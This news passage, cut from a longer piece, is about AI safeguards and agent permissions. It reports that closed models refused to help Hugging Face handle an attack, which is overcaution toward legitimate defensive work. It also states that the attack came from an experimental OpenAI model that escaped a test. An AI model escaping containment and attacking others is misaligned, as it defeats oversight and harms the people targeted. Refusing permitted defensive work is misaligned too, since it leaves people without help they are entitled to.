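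American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have urged governments to set stronger safeguards. Strict safeguards also have drawbacks, as Hugging Face found when closed models wouldn't help it deal with an attack. The attack turned out to come from an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. Avijit Ghosh, who works on policy at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. The company that deploys the agent has to choose those permissions whether or not the model's weights are public.
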